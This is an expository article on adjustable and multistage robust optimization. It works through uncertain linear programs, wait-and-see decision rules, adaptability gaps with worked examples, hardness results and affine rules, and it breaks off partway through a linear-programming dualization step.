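# Adjustable and multistage robust optimization: committing now, deciding later

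## Worst-case planning and the decisions that can wait

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for choosing quantities while data such as prices, demands or loads are still uncertain. It looks for a choice that stays acceptable for every value the unknowns might take. Adjustable robust optimization extends this to planners who must settle only part of the plan now and can decide the rest once some of the data are known. For example, a retailer builds warehouses years before it knows what customers will order, and then picks each week's deliveries as the orders come in. The methods come from operations research and engineering, but similar situations arise elsewhere. An AI system that must act before the person it serves has made their wishes clear also has some choices to make at once and others that could wait.

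### Plans that hold for a whole set of data

The theory starts from linear programs. In a linear program one chooses a vector $x$ of quantities so as to make a linear cost as small as possible within linear limits:

$$\min_x \{\, c^\top x : Ax \le b \,\}$$

The entries of $c$ are unit costs, and each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, sets one limit, such as a budget or a storage capacity. In practice, some of these numbers are forecasts and others are measurements, but textbooks treat them all as exact. Small errors in them can matter a good deal.

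Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, give the example of a company that makes two drugs from an active agent, which it extracts from two raw materials. On paper the materials contain 0.01 and 0.02 grams of the agent per kilogram. With these figures the best plan is to buy only the second material, for a profit of \$8,820. Suppose the true contents may differ from these figures by up to 0.5% for the first material and 2% for the second. If the second material is 2% weaker, the company has to make fewer packs than planned, and its profit falls by 21%, to \$6,929. Buying only the first material, whose content varies less, gives a profit of \$8,294 for any contents within those ranges, about 6% less than the \$8,820 expected from the original plan.

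An *uncertain linear program* is a family of linear programs with the same variables and the same list of constraints but different data. Write $\zeta$ for the uncertain data, so that the constraints become $A(\zeta)x \le b(\zeta)$. The *uncertainty set* $Z$ is the set of values of $\zeta$ that the plan must withstand. In the drug example $\zeta$ has two components, the contents are $0.01(1+0.005\,\zeta_1)$ and $0.02(1+0.02\,\zeta_2)$, and $Z$ is the square in which both components lie between $-1$ and $1$. A plan $x$ is *robust feasible* if

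$$A(\zeta)x \le b(\zeta) \quad \text{for every } \zeta \in Z.$$

Among the robust feasible plans, the robust optimal one has the lowest worst-case cost. (If the costs are uncertain too, one adds a variable $t$, minimizes $t$, and includes "cost at most $t$" among the constraints.)

"For every" means infinitely many conditions, but usually only a few of them bind. The drug company cannot buy negative amounts, so it only needs to check the case in which both materials are weakest. More generally, if a constraint is linear in $\zeta$ and a fixed plan satisfies it at two points, the plan satisfies it at every point between them, so when $Z$ is a polygon or its higher-dimensional analogue it is enough to check the corners. For a fixed plan, one can also check each constraint separately against its own worst data, even when those worst cases could never occur together. Ben-Tal and colleagues admit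 that this looks counterintuitive, since a link between the data of two constraints ought to matter, and add that it does matter once some decisions can wait.

The modeller chooses the shape of $Z$. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, list the usual choices, including a finite set of scenarios, an interval for each number, and an ellipsoid around the expected values. They also describe a variant in which at most $\Gamma$ coefficients of a constraint take their worst values at once, because all of them are unlikely to do so together. An ellipsoid suits a planner who treats a constraint's coefficients as random and wants the constraint to hold even when its slack is a few standard deviations below the mean. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, showed that this condition is equivalent to robust feasibility for a suitable ellipsoid.

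Stochastic programming, the older approach to uncertain data, treats $\zeta$ as random with a known probability distribution. It typically seeks the lowest expected cost among plans that satisfy the constraints with high probability. Robust optimization needs only the set $Z$, without probabilities, and evaluates a plan by its worst case in that set.

Planning for the worst case sometimes sacrifices very little performance. The 1998 paper compares two designs for a cantilever arm built of thin bars. One is optimal for the intended load, but some stray forces only a tenth as strong as that load make it more than 3,000 times less stiff than it is under the load itself. The robust design withstands all such stray forces and is only 0.24% less stiff under the intended load. Results of this kind concern small errors around a known value. When demand could be anywhere between nothing and a full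 warehouse, a good part of the cost of worst-case planning can come from committing early to decisions that could have waited.

### Three assumptions, and the one that adjustability drops

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, point out that the classical model rests on three assumptions that its users tacitly accept:

1. All decisions are *here-and-now decisions*. They receive their numerical values before the actual data are known.
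2. The constraints are hard. The planner cannot tolerate even a small violation for data in $Z$.
3. The planner can specify $Z$, and answers for the consequences of the plan when, and only when, the actual data lie in it.

Together, these assumptions leave only the robust feasible plans as sensible candidates. The second assumption suits engineering problems well. In a chemical plant, for example, each stage works on what the previous stage has produced, and a plan that uses more than that amount can stop the whole process. It suits a railway timetable less well, as Goerigk and Schöbel observe, because meeting every announced time under every disturbance would take very large buffers. Under the third assumption, the guarantees cover only data inside $Z$. Both assumptions can be relaxed, for example by letting violations grow in a controlled way as the data move further from their normal range.

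Adjustable robust optimization keeps the second and third assumptions and drops the first. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) gives the example of a factory's output next month, which the factory will set after it has seen this month's sales. This is a *wait-and-see decision*, one that the planner makes after some or all of the uncertain data are known. Treating it as here-and-now would wrongly require the planner to find a single output figure that is acceptable for every possible level of sales.

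Let $x$ stand for the here-and-now decisions and $y$ for the wait-and-see decisions, and let the constraints be $A(\zeta)x + By \le b(\zeta)$. Define $C(x,y,\zeta)$ as the total cost $c^\top x + d^\top y$ if all the constraints hold at $\zeta$, and as infinity if any of them fails. The two problems are then:

| | Static | Two-stage adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | $\displaystyle\min_{x}\,\min_{y}\,\max_{\zeta\in Z}\, C(x,y,\zeta)$ | $\displaystyle\min_{x}\,\max_{\zeta\in Z}\,\min_{y}\, C(x,y,\zeta)$ |
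| When $x$ is feasible | one $y$ works for every $\zeta$ | for every $\zeta$ some $y$ works |

The operators, read from left to right, follow the order of events. In the static problem, the planner picks $x$ and $y$ before the worst data arrive. In the adjustable problem, the planner picks $x$, the worst data for that $x$ arrive, and the planner then picks the best $y$ for those data. The planner must still choose $x$ to guard against the worst case over all possible data.

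Letting the decision $y$ wait until the data $\zeta$ are known never raises the optimal worst-case cost. For any static plan $(x,y)$, the planner in the adjustable problem can choose the same $x$ and use the same $y$ for every $\zeta$, so the adjustable worst-case cost is at most the static one. It can be lower when different data call for different values of $y$. Waiting can also make an infeasible problem feasible. If $y$ must equal $\zeta$, and $\zeta$ can be any number from 0 to 1, no fixed $y$ works, but setting $y=\zeta$ always does.

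One can also write the adjustable problem with a *decision rule*, a function $y(\cdot)$ that the planner chooses in advance and that maps the revealed data to a decision:

$$\min_{x,\,y(\cdot)} \Big\{\, c^\top x + \max_{\zeta\in Z} d^\top y(\zeta) \;:\; A(\zeta)x + By(\zeta) \le b(\zeta)\ \ \forall \zeta \in Z \Big\}$$

Choosing the best response after seeing $\zeta$ gives the same value as choosing beforehand a rule $y(\cdot)$ that assigns a response to every $\zeta$. The second version is difficult because the unknown is a whole function. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski remark that in general it is unclear even how to store a candidate solution, let alone find the best one. Most such problems are hard to solve exactly, so practitioners usually restrict $y(\cdot)$ to a simple form, most often an affine one.

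### Recourse, information and variables that decide nothing

In both problems, the matrix $B$ does not depend on $\zeta$. This condition, called *fixed recourse*, means that the coefficients multiplying the wait-and-see decisions are known with certainty. It holds when a unit ordered later reliably adds one unit to stock, but fails when an unknown share of late orders arrives damaged, or when the later decision is how much to invest at a rate of return not yet known. Because $y$ now varies with $\zeta$, the constraints would contain products of uncertain quantities if $B$ varied with it as well, and much of the convenience of linear programming would be lost.

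With more than two stages the planner also has to keep track of who knows what, and when. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a warehouse that places a replenishment order every day, at a time when it knows the demand of earlier days and not yet that of the current one. The order on day $t$ may then be any function of the earlier demands,

$$y_t = Y_t(\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_{t-1}),$$

and of nothing later. This requirement, that a decision use only data already revealed when it is made, is *non-anticipativity*. Put differently, if two possible demand histories agree up to day $t-1$, the order on day $t$ has to be the same in both, however much they differ afterwards. Ben-Tal and colleagues record the arrangement by giving each decision an "information base", a matrix $P_j$ such that decision $j$ may depend only on $P_j\zeta$. A zero matrix makes the decision here-and-now, and an identity matrix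 lets it depend on all the data. If sales reports reach the warehouse two days late, one changes the matrices and leaves the rest of the model alone.

Some variables in a linear program are not decisions at all. The constraint $|u_1| + |u_2| \le t$ is not linear, and the standard remedy is to add variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ and write

$$-y_k \le u_k \le y_k \ \ (k=1,2), \qquad y_1 + y_2 \le t.$$

The new variables are there only to verify that the absolute values add up to at most $t$. Ben-Tal and colleagues call them *analysis variables*. With exact data the two versions are equivalent, but with uncertain data they are equivalent only if the new variables may depend on the data. For example, let $u_1=\zeta$ and $u_2=1-\zeta$, with $\zeta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The absolute values always add up to exactly 1, so $t=1$ is enough. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are fixed in advance, however, each must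 be at least 1, the largest value its $u_i$ can take, so the constraint needs $t=2$ even though the real problem hasn't changed.

Slack variables behave the same way. The constraint $x \ge \zeta$ is easy to satisfy robustly. For exact data, many textbooks recommend rewriting it as $x - s = \zeta$ with $s \ge 0$, but if $s$ is fixed in advance, no choice of $x$ and $s$ satisfies this equation for two different values of $\zeta$. Since $y_1$, $y_2$ and $s$ do not represent real decisions, there is no reason to fix them early. Adjustability is therefore useful even when all of a planner's real decisions are here-and-now.

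### Where the field came from

A. L. Soyster published the first version of robust linear programming in 1973. He let each column of the constraint matrix vary in its own convex set, which gives an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its worst value at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later called this the most conservative version of the approach. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two further publications on the subject in the next two decades. Around 1997 several groups independently returned to it, with Kouvelis and Yu studying discrete problems, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, as well as El Ghaoui and his co-workers, studying convex ones. Optimizing over decision rules has a separate and older history in stochastic programming. *A Note on Decision Rules for Stochastic Programs* (Walkup and Wets, 1968) proved that two-stage problems with random right-hand sides have optimal rules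 that are continuous and piecewise linear, and that this result does not extend to three or more stages. Work in the 1970s examined the difficulties that arise when the rules must take a particular form. *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) brought the two lines of research together by splitting the variables of a robust linear program into adjustable and non-adjustable ones. It showed that the resulting problem is in most cases NP-hard, meaning roughly that no efficient general method is likely to exist, and proposed affine rules to get around this.

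### Supplies for $m$ towns

A small example makes the difference between the static and the adjustable problem easy to calculate. There are $m$ towns, and any one of them may need one unit of supplies. The need of town $i$ is $h_i$, and the uncertainty set is

$$Z = \Big\{\, h : h_i \ge 0 \text{ for all } i,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^m h_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

At the corners of the uncertainty set, either no town needs anything or one town needs a full unit. Between the corners, several towns may share the need, but the total never exceeds one unit.

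The planner can stock $x_i$ units in town $i$ now, at a cost of 1 per unit, and can send $y_i$ units there later, at a cost of $p$ per unit, with $p$ at least 1. Stock in one town is of no use to another. Each town's need must be met, so $x_i + y_i \ge h_i$ for every $i$. The static problem is

$$\min_{x,\,y\ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_i x_i + p\sum_i y_i \;:\; x_i + y_i \ge h_i \ \ \forall i,\ \forall h \in Z \Big\},$$

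and the adjustable problem is

$$\min_{x\ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_i x_i + \max_{h\in Z}\ \min_{y \ge 0} \Big\{ p\sum_i y_i \;:\; x_i + y_i \ge h_i \ \ \forall i \Big\} \Big\}.$$

Recourse is fixed because each unit sent delivers one unit at a known price. All the needs become known at the same moment, so non-anticipativity only requires that the stocking decisions not depend on them, while every shipment can depend on all of them. If the towns reported one after another and a truck had to leave after the first report, its load could depend only on that report. The limit on the sum of the towns' needs links the constraints, and a static plan cannot use such a link. In the static problem, the planner must fix every late shipment before learning which town is in need, even though the trucks leave afterwards.

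## How much waiting is worth in the worst case

In a cost problem, the *adaptability gap* is the static worst-case cost divided by the adjustable worst-case cost:

$$\text{adaptability gap} = \frac{z_{\text{static}}}{z_{\text{adj}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{static}}$ and $z_{\text{adj}}$ are the optimal values of the two problems, and the ratio makes sense when both are positive. It is never below 1, because waiting never raises the worst-case cost. When it equals 1, waiting does not lower that cost either. *Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* instead uses the difference between the two optimal values, and interprets it as the value of information and of the timing of decisions. The ratio is convenient because it stays the same when all costs double.

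### Stocking ten towns, or two

In the static version of the town example, the fixed quantities $x_i + y_i$ must cover town $i$'s largest possible need, which is one unit. A late unit costs at least as much as an early one, so the planner stocks one unit in every town and pays $m$.

In the adjustable version, suppose the planner has stocked $x_i \le 1$ units in town $i$. Once the needs are known, the cheapest response is to send each town exactly what it lacks, which costs

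$$p \sum_i \max(h_i - x_i,\, 0).$$

This is a convex function of $h$, so it is largest at a corner of $Z$. At the corner where town $i$ needs a full unit, the late shipment costs $p(1-x_i)$. The worst case is therefore a need in the town with the least stock, and stocking more than that minimum anywhere else is a waste. The planner should leave every town short by the same amount $t$, between 0 and 1, for a total worst-case cost of

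$$m(1-t) + p\,t.$$

This is linear in $t$, so either $t=0$ or $t=1$ is optimal. At $t=0$ the planner stocks everything and pays $m$. At $t=1$ the planner stocks nothing, sends one unit to whichever town turns out to need it, and pays $p$. The adjustable cost is therefore $\min(m,p)$, and the gap is the larger of 1 and $m/p$.

With ten towns and $p=3$, the static cost is 10 and the adjustable cost is 3. A late unit costs three times as much as an early one, but the adjustable planner buys only one. With two towns and the same price, stocking both early costs 2, less than one late delivery, so both planners pay 2 and waiting gains nothing.

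One can now let several towns need supplies at the same time. Replace $Z$ by the set in which each $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the needs add up to at most $k$. Up to a change of notation, this is the "budget of uncertainty" set that El Housni and Goyal (2018), in *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets*, describe as widely used in practice, because the planner can choose how much total deviation to guard against. For a whole number $k$, the worst case now hits the $k$ towns with the least stock. Equal stocks are still optimal, since the cost is convex and treats all towns alike, and the same calculation gives an adjustable cost of $\min(m, kp)$. For ten towns and $p=3$:

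| Full needs that can occur at once ($k$) | Static cost | Adjustable cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 4 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The static cost is the same in every row because any single town may need a full unit, and a static plan has to cover each town separately. At $k=10$ the uncertainty set is a box, so each need can take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, and all ten towns may need a full unit at once. Supplying them takes ten units at a price of at least 1 each. No plan can therefore have a worst-case cost below 10, and the static plan already achieves 10.

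With $k=1$, the static planner buys the same stock as the box would require, and so pays to prepare for ten emergencies that can each happen but cannot happen together. An adjustable planner needs a response only to the combinations in $Z$, which accounts for the whole gain of 7 units.

### One uncertain number in two constraints

In the town example the gap is limited by the number of towns. De Ruiter, Ben-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Adjustable Robust Optimization with Decision Rules Based on Inexact Revealed Data*, give a program with only two variables and one uncertain number, for which there is no limit:

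$$\max_{x \ge 0,\; y}\; x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (1+a)x + y \le 1, \qquad -ax \le y, \qquad \text{for all } a \in [0, L].$$

One can think of $x$ as the size of an order paid from a budget of 1. Each unit costs 1 plus a surcharge $a$, and a negative $y$ is a rebate of at most the surcharge.

If both variables are here-and-now, the second constraint must hold at $a=0$, which forces $y \ge 0$. The planner cannot count on a rebate, because there may be no surcharge to refund. The first constraint must hold at $a=L$, where it becomes $(1+L)x + y \le 1$. The best choice is then $y=0$ and $x = 1/(1+L)$.

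Now let $y$ wait until $a$ is known exactly. The planner takes the full rebate, $y(a) = -ax$, and the first constraint turns into

$$(1+a)x - ax = x \le 1.$$

The uncertain number has dropped out, and the optimum is 1 for every $L$. In a problem that maximizes, the natural gap is the adjustable value divided by the static one, here $1+L$. With $L=9$ the static planner orders a tenth of what the adjustable planner orders, and as $L$ grows the ratio grows without bound. (The rule depends on an exact reading of $a$; de Ruiter and colleagues wrote the example to study what happens when the reading is inaccurate.)

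Again the static plan guards against an impossible combination, a surcharge of $L$ in one constraint and 0 in the other. This accounts for the entire loss. To see why, suppose the constraints have separate surcharges, $a_1$ in the first and $a_2$ in the second, that vary independently between 0 and $L$. The combination $a_1 = L$, $a_2 = 0$ is now possible, and when it occurs, even a planner who waits needs $y \ge 0$ and $(1+L)x + y \le 1$. The adjustable optimum therefore falls to $1/(1+L)$, the static value.

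### When waiting gains nothing

The box of needs and the toy program with two independent surcharges both have *constraint-wise uncertainty*, which means that the uncertain data split into separate blocks, one for each constraint, and any value of one block can occur with any values of the others. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues proved in 2004 that in this case, under some regularity conditions, the static and adjustable problems have the same optimal value. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) restates the result as the existence of an optimal decision rule that is constant. It also warns that the term has a different meaning in static robust optimization. Links between the data of different constraints don't affect a fixed plan, but when decisions can wait, assuming there are no such links restricts $Z$, and many problems don't satisfy that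 assumption.

With fixed recourse the proof is short. Fix the here-and-now decisions $x$, let $\zeta_i$ be the block of data that belongs to constraint $i$, and write that constraint as

$$B_i\, y \le r_i(\zeta_i), \qquad r_i(\zeta_i) = b_i(\zeta_i) - A_i(\zeta_i)x.$$

The quantity $r_i(\zeta_i)$ is the room that the data leave for $y$ in constraint $i$. If the set is closed and bounded, some value $\zeta_i^*$ leaves the least room. Because the blocks vary independently, the combination $\zeta^* = (\zeta_1^*, \zeta_2^*, \dots)$ belongs to $Z$, so one possible scenario is the worst for all constraints at once. An adjustable plan must have a response $y^*$ to this scenario, and because $y^*$ fits into the least room in every constraint, it works for all data. The planner could therefore have committed to $y^*$ from the start, at a cost no higher than the adjustable plan's worst case, so waiting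 does not improve the worst case here.

The argument extends to problems in which only part of the data is private to single constraints and the rest is shared. For each value of the shared data, the planner can assume the worst private data and choose $y$ accordingly, so the rule needs to depend only on the shared data. If the town problem included a regional storm forecast, and road delays varied independently from town to town, the planner could ignore reports about the roads and lose nothing in the worst case.

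The result is harder to prove when uncertain numbers multiply $y$, because which data are worst may then depend on $y$. Suppose some finite collection of data values together rules out every $y$. If each block ranges over a convex set and the constraints are linear in the data, one can replace the values within each block by a suitable weighted average. The constraints at the averaged data then contradict each other, and since the averaged data lie in $Z$, a single scenario rules out every $y$. Marandi and den Hertog extended the equality to nonlinear problems in 2018. The version of their theorem used in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) requires the uncertainty set to be constraint-wise, convex and compact (closed and bounded), and each constraint function to be convex in the wait-and-see decisions and concave in the data.

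Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give finite upper and lower bounds on all variables as an example of a sufficient regularity condition. Without such bounds, waiting can help even when the uncertainty is constraint-wise. Suppose a planner orders $y$ units, a share $w$ of the order arrives intact, and the need is $v$, so the order must satisfy $w y \ge v$. The data satisfy $0 \le w \le 1$ and $0 \le v \le \sqrt{w}$, which is a convex and compact set, and the uncertainty is constraint-wise because there is only one constraint. If the planner knows $w$ and $v$ before ordering, $v/w$ units are enough, or none when $w=0$. No fixed order works for all possible data, because the required amount can be as large as $1/\sqrt{w}$, which grows without limit as $w$ approaches 0. If the supplier accepts orders of at most $M$ units, waiting no longer helps, because when $0 < w < 1/M^2$ and $v = \sqrt{w}$, even the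 largest order is too small, whether the planner places it before or after the data arrive.

### Bounds from a single scenario

Most problems lie between the two extremes, with data that are neither independent across constraints nor strongly linked. For an important class of them, one can limit the gap just by looking at the shape of the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal (2018), in *A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies in Two-stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, study *covering problems* of the form

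$$Ax + By(h) \ge h \quad \forall h \in Z, \qquad x \ge 0,\; y(h) \ge 0,$$

in which only the needs $h$ are uncertain. The town example has this form, as do many problems of facility location and network design.

If $Z$ contains a scenario $u$ such that $\beta u \ge h$ componentwise for every $h$ in $Z$, then the gap is at most $\beta$. Multiplying the best adjustable plan's here-and-now decisions $x^*$ and its response $y^*(u)$ by $\beta$ gives a fixed plan that covers $\beta u$, and therefore every scenario in $Z$. This fixed plan costs $\beta$ times what the adjustable plan costs at $u$, which is at most $\beta$ times the adjustable worst case.

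If $Z$ is symmetric about a centre $u$, the factor is at most 2. For every scenario $h$, the set also contains its mirror image $2u - h$, and needs are never negative, so $h \le 2u$. The factor is exactly 2 for two towns with $p=1$ whose needs always add up to one unit. $Z$ is then a line segment centred at half a unit for each town. A static plan must provide one unit for each town and costs 2, while a planner who waits pays 1.

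Bertsimas and Goyal proved in 2010 that the factor of two holds even against a stronger benchmark, if the uncertainty set and the probability distribution are both symmetric. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that they compared the static robust solution with a fully adaptable plan that minimizes *expected* cost. A similar argument pairs each scenario with its mirror image and adds the adaptable plan's decisions for the two. The sum covers $2u$, and therefore everything in the set. Averaged over all pairs, it costs exactly twice the adaptable plan's expected cost, so at least one pair yields a static plan that costs no more than this. The argument also works when decisions must be integers, as some must be in Bertsimas and Goyal's problem, because the sum of integers is an integer.

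The condition on the probabilities matters. Suppose a single town needs one unit with probability 1/100 and otherwise needs nothing. The interval from 0 to 1 is symmetric, but the distribution is far from symmetric. If a late unit costs 3, waiting costs 0.03 on average, while the static plan costs 1.

Bertsimas, Goyal and Sun later related the quality of static solutions to the degree of symmetry of a set. One can measure this degree by a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. Start at any scenario $h$, walk in a straight line to the centre $u$, and continue beyond it for $\sigma$ times the distance already covered. The set has symmetry $\sigma$ if, with the best choice of centre, this is the largest value for which the walk always ends inside the set. In formulas, $u + \sigma(u-h)$ belongs to $Z$ for every $h$ in $Z$. As needs are never negative, this gives

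$$h \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)u,$$

and so a bound of $1 + 1/\sigma$ on the gap. A perfectly symmetric set has $\sigma = 1$, which returns the factor of two. The original town set, where needs add up to at most one unit, has $\sigma = 1/m$, and the bound is $m+1$.

Choosing $u$ directly gives a slightly better bound for the towns. The scenario in which each town needs $1/m$ of a unit, multiplied by $m$, covers every scenario, so the gap is at most $m$. It is exactly $m$ when late and early units cost the same. Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal note that the loss from static solutions can grow in proportion to $m$ for general convex sets. It cannot grow faster in their model, because they scale the needs so that each lies between 0 and 1 and can reach 1 on its own, and a convex set with this property always contains the scenario used above. If the squares of the needs, instead of the needs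 themselves, add up to at most 1, the factor is only $\sqrt{m}$, or 10 for a hundred towns.

The position of the set matters too. If every town needs between 90 and 110 units, multiplying the scenario of 100 units each by 1.1 covers all the others, so waiting can lower the worst-case cost by at most a factor of 1.1, however the needs are linked. This fits the earlier observation that worst-case planning adds little cost when the only uncertainty is small errors around a known value.

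For a class of maximization problems, *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* derives a related bound by comparing $Z$ with the constraint-wise set built from it. If that larger set fits inside $Z$ when scaled by $\rho$, the adjustable optimum is at most $1/\rho$ times the static one. For the towns, the constraint-wise set is the box, which fits when scaled by $1/m$.

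The covering bounds all rely on multiplying a plan by a constant, which some problems do not permit. If the towns have no storage and the planner has one truck that carries one unit, a planner who waits can always send the truck to the town that needs it, but no static plan is feasible. The bounds also require the uncertainty to be confined to the right-hand side. In the toy program, the interval $[0,L]$ is symmetric, but the gap is still $1+L$ because the uncertain number multiplies the decision $x$.

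### Average gains and the value of keeping options open

Waiting can lower the expected cost even when the worst-case gap is 1. Stochastic programming usually measures the value of later decisions by this reduction in expected cost. In the two-town example with $p=3$, the worst-case gap is 1. If neither town needs anything with probability one half, and each town alone needs a unit with probability one quarter, then stocking both towns costs 2, while waiting costs 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average. Stocking one town in advance costs 1 and saves only 0.75 in expected shipping costs. A planner who minimizes expected cost therefore stocks nothing, which costs 0.5 less on average than stocking both towns, as a planner who guards against the worst case would do.

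There are also bounds on the average gain from waiting. The 2010 survey cites work by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák on the stochastic knapsack problem, in which one packs items of random size into a limited space and learns each item's size only when packing it. On average, the best adaptive packing is worth at most a constant times as much as the best one fixed in advance. Despite such bounds, the survey predicts that adaptive methods will do substantially better than static ones in problems with many periods. This is a judgement about typical problems, and the gain depends heavily on which scenarios can coincide, as the table for the ten towns shows.

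Economists have studied the value of waiting under the name option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the irreversible development of a natural area, and Henry (1974) analysed irreversible investments more generally. Both showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their expected values will make irreversible choices too readily, even without risk aversion, because this ignores what the planner may learn later. Suppose developing a piece of land is worth 6, and preserving it will turn out to be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. A planner who must decide now develops the land, since 6 is more than the expected 5. A planner who can wait to learn the value of preservation gets 10 half of the time and 6 otherwise, which is 8 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 2, so the planner should wait if doing so loses less than 2 in early revenue.

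In the worst case, the same option is worth nothing. Developing at once guarantees 6. If the planner waits, the worst news is that preservation has no value, and the planner then develops and gets 6. A planner who looks only at the worst case would therefore give up no revenue in order to wait. If instead development is worth 10 when preservation is worth 0, and 0 when preservation is worth 10, either immediate choice could yield nothing, whereas waiting guarantees 10. Waiting improves the guarantee only if every commitment the planner could make today would, in some possible scenario, yield less than waiting guarantees.

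## Affine decision rules and how they are computed

The town and surcharge examples were small enough to solve by hand. For larger problems, a computer has to find the decision rule, and it can only search among functions that a list of numbers can describe, such as polynomials up to some degree. Flexible families need very long lists. The lecture notes *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* give the example of a polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables, which has about 30 million coefficients.

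If recourse is fixed and $Z$ has only a few corners, the planner can choose one response for each corner instead of a formula for $y(\cdot)$. Any other scenario is a weighted average of corners, and because the constraints are linear, the same weighted average of the responses satisfies them in that scenario. This works well for the town set, which has only $m+1$ corners. But if each of 24 demands can vary independently within an interval, the set has $2^{24}$ corners, more than 16 million.

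### Why the general problem is hard

Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, give a short proof that the adjustable problem is NP-hard even when the later decisions can use all the data. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logical puzzle with $m$ statements, each true or false, and $N$ clauses such as "statement 1 or statement 2 or not statement 3". The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such puzzles.

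To turn the puzzle into an adjustable problem, let the uncertain data be numbers $z_1,\dots,z_m$ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Each clause $i$ gets one wait-and-see decision $y_i$. For the clause above, the constraints are

$$y_i(z) \ge z_1, \qquad y_i(z) \ge z_2, \qquad y_i(z) \ge 1 - z_3,$$

and the planner minimizes the worst case of $\sum_i (y_i(z) - 1)$. After seeing $z$, the planner sets each $y_i$ to the largest of its three lower limits. The sum is then convex in $z$, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box, where every $z_j$ is 0 or 1. At a corner, $y_i$ is 1 if the assignment satisfies clause $i$ and 0 if it does not. The optimal value is therefore 0 when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and $-1$ or less when none does. Anyone who could solve adjustable problems efficiently could solve these puzzles too. The uncertainty set here is a plain box and the recourse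 is fixed, so neither condition makes the general problem easy.

### From a function to a list of coefficients

The affine rules that Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed in 2004 have the form

$$y(\zeta) = q + Q\zeta.$$

With $k$ wait-and-see decisions and $L$ uncertain numbers, the unknowns are now the $k$ entries of $q$ and the $kL$ entries of $Q$. The planner chooses them in advance, together with $x$, and the rule then sets the wait-and-see decisions once $\zeta$ is known. For example, a factory's rule might be to make 100 units plus nine tenths of the previous month's sales. The planner chooses the 100 and the nine tenths now and calculates the output next month.

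With this rule in place, the adjustable problem becomes

$$\min_{x,\,q,\,Q}\Big\{\, c^\top x + \max_{\zeta\in Z} d^\top(q+Q\zeta) \;:\; A(\zeta)x + B(q+Q\zeta) \le b(\zeta)\ \ \forall \zeta\in Z \Big\}.$$

This is the *affinely adjustable robust counterpart*, where "robust counterpart" is the usual name for the problem of finding the best plan that withstands all of $Z$. The best affine rule is never worse than the best static plan, because a rule with $Q=0$ is a static plan, and it is never better than the best rule of any shape. The planner can guarantee the computed cost, since the rule satisfies every constraint and can be carried out as it stands. However, this guaranteed cost may be higher than necessary. Delage and Iancu point out that it may even be infinite, because some problems have feasible rules but no feasible affine one.

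In the logical puzzle, setting every $y_i$ to 1 is always feasible and gives the value 0, and no affine rule does better, whatever the clauses are. Each clause $i$ is satisfied at some pair of opposite corners of the box, because if exactly one of its three parts is true at one corner, the other two are true at the opposite corner. An affine $y_i$ must be at least 1 at both corners, so it is also at least 1 halfway between them, at the centre of the box. This holds for every clause, so the sum at the centre is at least 0. The affine restriction makes the problem easy to solve, but the answer is then the same for every puzzle, solvable or not.

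### From "for all" to a linear program

The affine problem has finitely many unknowns, but each constraint must hold for all of the infinitely many $\zeta$ in $Z$. With fixed recourse, four steps turn the problem into an ordinary linear program. The steps are the same for every constraint, so it is enough to follow one.

**Substitute the rule.** Suppose the data enter the constraint linearly, with left-hand coefficients $a^0 + \sum_l \zeta_l a^l$ for $x$ and a right-hand side $b^0 + \sum_l \zeta_l b^l$. Let $\beta$ be the matching row of $B$, and $Q_l$ the column of $Q$ that multiplies $\zeta_l$. After inserting $y = q+Q\zeta$ and collecting everything that multiplies each $\zeta_l$, one gets

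$$s^\top \zeta \le r \quad \forall \zeta\in Z, \qquad s_l = a^l x + \beta Q_l - b^l, \qquad r = b^0 - a^0x - \beta q.$$

The number $s_l$ measures how sensitive the constraint is to $\zeta_l$, and $r$ is the constraint's slack when all the data are zero. Both are linear in the unknowns $x$, $q$ and $Q$.

**Take the worst case.** Let $Z$ be a nonempty bounded set described by linear inequalities, $G\zeta \le g$. The constraint holds for all data exactly when it holds for the worst data:

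$$\max_\zeta \{\, s^\top\zeta : G\zeta \le g \,\} \le r.$$

A linear program cannot contain this condition as it stands, because its left-hand side is itself an optimization problem.

**Dualize the maximum.** Multiply each inequality that describes $Z$ by some number $\lambda_j \ge 0$ and add them up. Every $\zeta$ in $Z$ then satisfies $\lambda^\top G\zeta \le \lambda^\top g$. If the multipliers are such that $G^\top\lambda = s$, the left side is just $s^\top\zeta$, so $g^\top\lambda$ is an upper limit on $s^\top\zeta$ over the whole of $Z$. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the smallest upper limit of this kind equals the maximum, and the condition becomes

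$$\min_\lambda \{\, g^\top\lambda : G^\top\lambda = s,\ \lambda\ge 0 \,\} \le r.$$

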